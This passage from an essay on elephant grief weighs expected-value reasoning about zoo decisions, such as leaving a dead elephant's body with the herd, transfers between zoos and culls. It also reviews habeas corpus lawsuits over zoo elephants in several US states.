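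The objection is fairly weak for elephants because few of them live in zoos and many of the possible precautions take a few hours of a keeper's time.

Tiny probabilities are a more serious problem for anyone who multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose someone tells a zoo that disinfecting a barn has a one in a million chance of causing 100 million units of suffering to bacteria. The expected harm is 100 units. If living in a dirty barn would certainly cause four elephants 10 units of suffering each, or 40 in total, the zoo should apparently leave the barn dirty. Almost nobody believes this, and anyone can produce the same result by imagining a large enough harm.

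The obvious solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Sebo does by requiring that a chance be non-negligible, but any exact threshold is arbitrary, and small risks add up. If a company ignores every risk below one in a thousand and takes a thousand independent risks of one in two thousand, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will cause harm. The company should therefore apply the threshold to its whole policy rather than to each decision separately.

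None of this makes much difference to decisions about elephants. Bacteria dominate the calculation only because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of them. The chance that an elephant feels the loss of a close companion is not tiny, and the number of companions is small.

### A zoo decides whether to leave a body

Suppose a zoo can leave a dead elephant with her four companions overnight. The numbers in this example are invented. If the companions feel the loss, the welfare of each will fall by 10 units, and time with the body will halve that fall. Access would then save 5 units per companion, or 20 in total. Leaving the body also does 2 units of harm, because the delay makes the post-mortem less useful and keeps the elephants out of part of their barn.

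If *p* is the probability that the elephants feel the loss, the expected benefit of access is 20*p*. Access is worthwhile if 20*p* is greater than 2, or *p* is above 10%.

| Probability of felt loss | Expected benefit of access | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The zoo therefore has a good reason to leave the body even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that its elephants feel nothing about the death.

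The result depends at least as much on the other assumptions. If only one of the four was close to the dead elephant and the others would feel nothing, access could save only 5 units, and the threshold would rise to 40%. It would also be 40% if all four might feel the loss but access had only a one in four chance of helping. If the elephant may have died of an infection that could spread to the others, the harm from access might be 30 units. Access would then be a mistake even if the zoo were certain the elephants were grieving, because it could save at most 20.

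Access might also make things worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it halves the loss, a 30% chance that it does nothing and a 20% chance that it increases the loss by half. The expected saving for each companion then falls from 5 units to 1.5, and the threshold rises to 33%.

The three approaches agree for most probabilities. They could disagree at 5%, where the zoo should remove the body according to the calculation. Sebo's argument implies that the zoo must consider the elephants' possible loss, but not what it must then do. A panel using Birch's method might decide that even a fairly unlikely benefit justifies a delay of only one night.

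### What zoos do after a death

In October 2026 the Sedgwick County Zoo in Kansas euthanised Stephanie, a 55-year-old African elephant and the matriarch of its herd, after her health declined. The zoo said in an announcement carried by Salina Post (*Elephant who lived at Kansas zoo since 1972 has died*, 2026) that the herd then "had the opportunity to spend time with her and process the loss".

Giving the elephants this opportunity was a sensible precaution, but the phrase "process the loss" implies that they felt a loss and that seeing the body helped. The announcement does not describe what they did at the body or how they behaved afterwards. Even if they were not grieving, they may have benefited, for example by having less reason to search for the missing animal once they had seen and smelled its body.

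The survey of horse owners described earlier weakly supports this, because an owner who takes the trouble to let a horse see a dead companion may also look after the bereaved horse better in other ways.

Zoos could study how time with a dead companion's body affects the survivors while still giving every elephant access. Several zoos could agree to toss a coin after each death to decide whether the survivors get two hours or a whole night with the body. They would record how much the survivors ate, called and kept to themselves, and compare this with records from before the death. If the longer visit made no difference, vets could start the post-mortem sooner. Such a trial would take years because elephants die rarely, and it could not show whether a two-hour visit is better than no visit. It would still be more informative than announcements about individual deaths.

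Days after Stephanie's death, Kimba, a 48-year-old elephant, died at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado, where she had lived since 1981. A photograph published with White (2026), *Cheyenne Mountain Zoo mourns loss of Kimba*, describes another elephant, Lucky, as her "bestie". If that is accurate, keepers who want to know whether elephants grieve should watch Lucky especially closely and compare her behavior with that of elephants less close to Kimba.

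### Moving elephants between zoos

Moving elephants between zoos may matter more than whether they can visit a dead companion's body, because an elephant separated from a companion by a transfer may miss her for years. This concern is just as strong if elephants cannot understand death, since a companion's absence can distress them without any concept of death.

In October 2025 the Pittsburgh Zoo moved two sisters, Victoria and Zuri, to its breeding centre in another county. Three other females, Angeline, Savanna and Tasha, stayed behind. A week earlier, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, had asked a court to free all five. Haswell reports in *Court orders advance lawsuit from animal rights group against the Pittsburgh Zoo* that the group accuses the zoo of separating mothers from calves too early and disrupting bonded groups. The zoo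 replies that it is accredited and its elephants are thriving.

The move kept the sisters together, which probably protected their closest relationship, but it separated them from three elephants they had lived with. Whether this caused serious distress depends on how close the five were. Records of which elephants rested, fed and played together would help to determine that.

The hormone evidence from zoos covers only six departures, too few to settle the matter. But it takes little effort to record friendships for a few months before choosing which elephants to move, and to move close companions together. A transfer, unlike a death, can also be reversed. If an elephant eats badly and keeps calling after her companion leaves, the zoo can bring the companion back or send her to join it.

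Campaigners face the same problem, because moving elephants to a sanctuary is also a transfer. A sanctuary may offer far more space, but an elephant that leaves her only friend behind could be worse off at first. This is a reason to move companions together rather than keep them all in a small enclosure.

### Culls and whole families

Earlier culls in South Africa harmed the survivors, so managers have a reason to consider whole families when deciding which elephants to kill. South Africa's 2008 national standards for managing elephants allow managers to cull an elephant from a group of females and calves only if they cull the entire group, which prevents them from leaving orphans.

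Suppose a manager has already decided to kill eight elephants, and can kill either a whole family of eight or two from each of four families of eight. The second option leaves 24 survivors in those families. If, to use invented figures, each survivor has a 20% chance of grief that amounts to 10 units of harm, the second option adds 48 units of expected harm (24 × 10 × 0.2). Even at a 5% chance, it adds 12. When the number of deaths is fixed, a small chance of grief is enough to favour killing a whole family.

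The number of deaths is not always fixed, however. If the rule leads the manager to kill a family of eleven instead of eight separate elephants, the three extra deaths are a serious harm in themselves. Elephants also have friends outside their families, so killing a whole family may still leave other elephants bereaved. And the calculation does not justify the decision to kill elephants at all. The manager would first have to show that contraception, moving the elephants and giving them more land would all fail.

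In August 2024, during a severe drought, Namibia announced that it would kill 83 elephants and several hundred other wild animals, partly to provide meat. The following month, Zimbabwe announced that it would cull 200 elephants. Readers cannot tell from these totals whether hunters would remove whole families, take a few animals from many families, or shoot mainly lone males. Governments would need to publish the age, sex and group of each elephant killed so that the harm to survivors could be assessed.

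### Court cases in New York and Colorado

The Nonhuman Rights Project has asked courts in several American states to release elephants to sanctuaries under habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging whether a detention is lawful.

The best known of these elephants is Happy, who lived at the Bronx Zoo in New York. Happy had passed a mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark that researchers have placed on its head. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against her release. Plant Based News reports in *Lawyers Keep Fighting For Happy The Elephant After Legal Defeat* that five of the seven judges held that habeas corpus does not apply to animals, and the other two dissented.

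Colorado's Supreme Court reached the same result 6–0 in January 2025, in a case about Kimba, Lucky and three other elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. ABA Journal's *Animal Law* quotes Justice Maria Berkenkotter, who wrote that the legal question "does not turn on our regard for these majestic animals". She concluded that an elephant cannot bring a habeas corpus claim because it is not a person. Kimba died at the zoo in 2026.

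### Pennsylvania, Los Angeles and Hawaii

The Pennsylvania case briefly went further. In January 2026, Judge Mary McGinley issued the state's first habeas corpus order for an animal, according to *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals* (Holt, 2026). The order would have required the Pittsburgh Zoo to justify keeping the elephants if it failed to get the case dismissed, but the zoo won a dismissal in February.

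McGinley reasoned mainly from the meaning of "person". Pennsylvania's habeas corpus law protects "any person", and the state's general definition of a person covers corporations, partnerships, trusts and "natural persons". She took a natural person to be a human being, and thought that any change was best left to the legislature. On 5 October 2026 an appeal court adopted her opinion as its own. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, wrote more bluntly that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ", meaning that movable property has no right to habeas corpus. The court marked the decision as non-precedential, so it does not bind judges in later cases.

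In Los Angeles, the dispute has been about where the elephants are. Berry (2025), writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project, describes several days of attempts to file a petition for Billy and Tina, two Asian elephants at the Los Angeles Zoo. The court accepted it on 20 May 2025. The next day the zoo announced that the pair had gone to Tulsa, Oklahoma, a transfer it had planned before the petition. According to its *Civil Rights Group* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project then asked the court to keep the case, arguing that the court still had authority although the elephants had left California.

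The most recent case is before Hawaii's Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 9 November 2026 about Mari, 51, and Vaigai, 41, two Asian elephants that have lived at the Honolulu Zoo for decades. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) explains that the group was asking only for a hearing on whether the elephants could go free. Two lower courts had refused this request. Eugene Fahey, a former judge of the New York court that ruled on Happy, supported it in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). The Hawaiian court had not announced a decision by 12 November, when blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026) described the hearing.

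### What experts told the courts about mourning

In the Pennsylvania case, nine elephant scientists submitted written statements. One of them was Joyce Poole, who had brought water to Tonie 45 years earlier. *Brief of the Appellant* (Cramer-Cohen and Davis, 2026) summarises the statements as establishing that elephants "grieve their dead", plan, remember, teach one another and make their own decisions.

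Karen McComb, who led the experiments with skulls at Amboseli, writes in *Declaration of Karen McComb* that elephants first try to lift a dying or dead companion, then appear to realise that they can no longer help it. They then guard the body, behaviour she calls "grief-stricken". Mothers may stay with a dead calf for a long time but do not treat it as a live one. Citing Poole, McComb adds that elephants around a body move slowly and call little. She concludes that elephants seem to have some understanding that death is permanent.

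These observations make a minimal concept of death more plausible but do not establish it. An elephant may stop lifting a body because her efforts keep failing, without expecting later attempts to fail. Slow movements and silence could reflect grief, caution or close attention to a smell. McComb also mentions that elephants prefer the bones of their own species, but in this passage omits her finding that families showed no special interest in their own matriarch's skull, evidence that a zoo's lawyer would surely have raised at a hearing.

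McComb also argues that an animal that can recognise itself in a mirror can probably understand some aspects of death. This inference is weak, because an elephant could have Monsó's minimal concept of death without thinking about herself.

McGinley dismissed the Pennsylvania case before hearing evidence, so the zoo's lawyers never questioned McComb about any of this. The decision therefore does not reject the claim that elephants grieve. McGinley called the elephants "extraordinary nonhumans" and praised the group's aims. Berkenkotter also kept her regard for the elephants separate from the legal question. Better evidence of mourning would not have changed either judge's reasoning, because both relied on the fact that elephants are not human.

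The Nonhuman Rights Project mainly argued that elephants are autonomous, meaning that they direct their own lives, and that autonomy is the basis of the right to liberty. This argument did not depend on grief either. In the group's view, being a legal person means being able to hold a legal right, so a court should first ask whether elephants have the right to liberty. McGinley first asked whether they were persons. The Pittsburgh Zoo's *Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss Petition* (2025) accused the group of asking the court to disregard the statute and rewrite judge-made common law.

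Evidence of grief may have more influence on judges who are willing to consider extending the law. In 2026 Michigan's Supreme Court declined to hear a case about chimpanzees in a zoo. *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard the case, given evidence that chimpanzees "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn".

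Legal persons and moral patients are different categories. A corporation is a legal person in Pennsylvania although it feels nothing, and someone who beats an elephant wrongs her even if the law classes her as property. Legislators can protect elephants without making them legal persons, just as they already ban cruelty to other animals. They could require zoos to keep close companions together, or to leave a body with the herd when there is no risk of infection.
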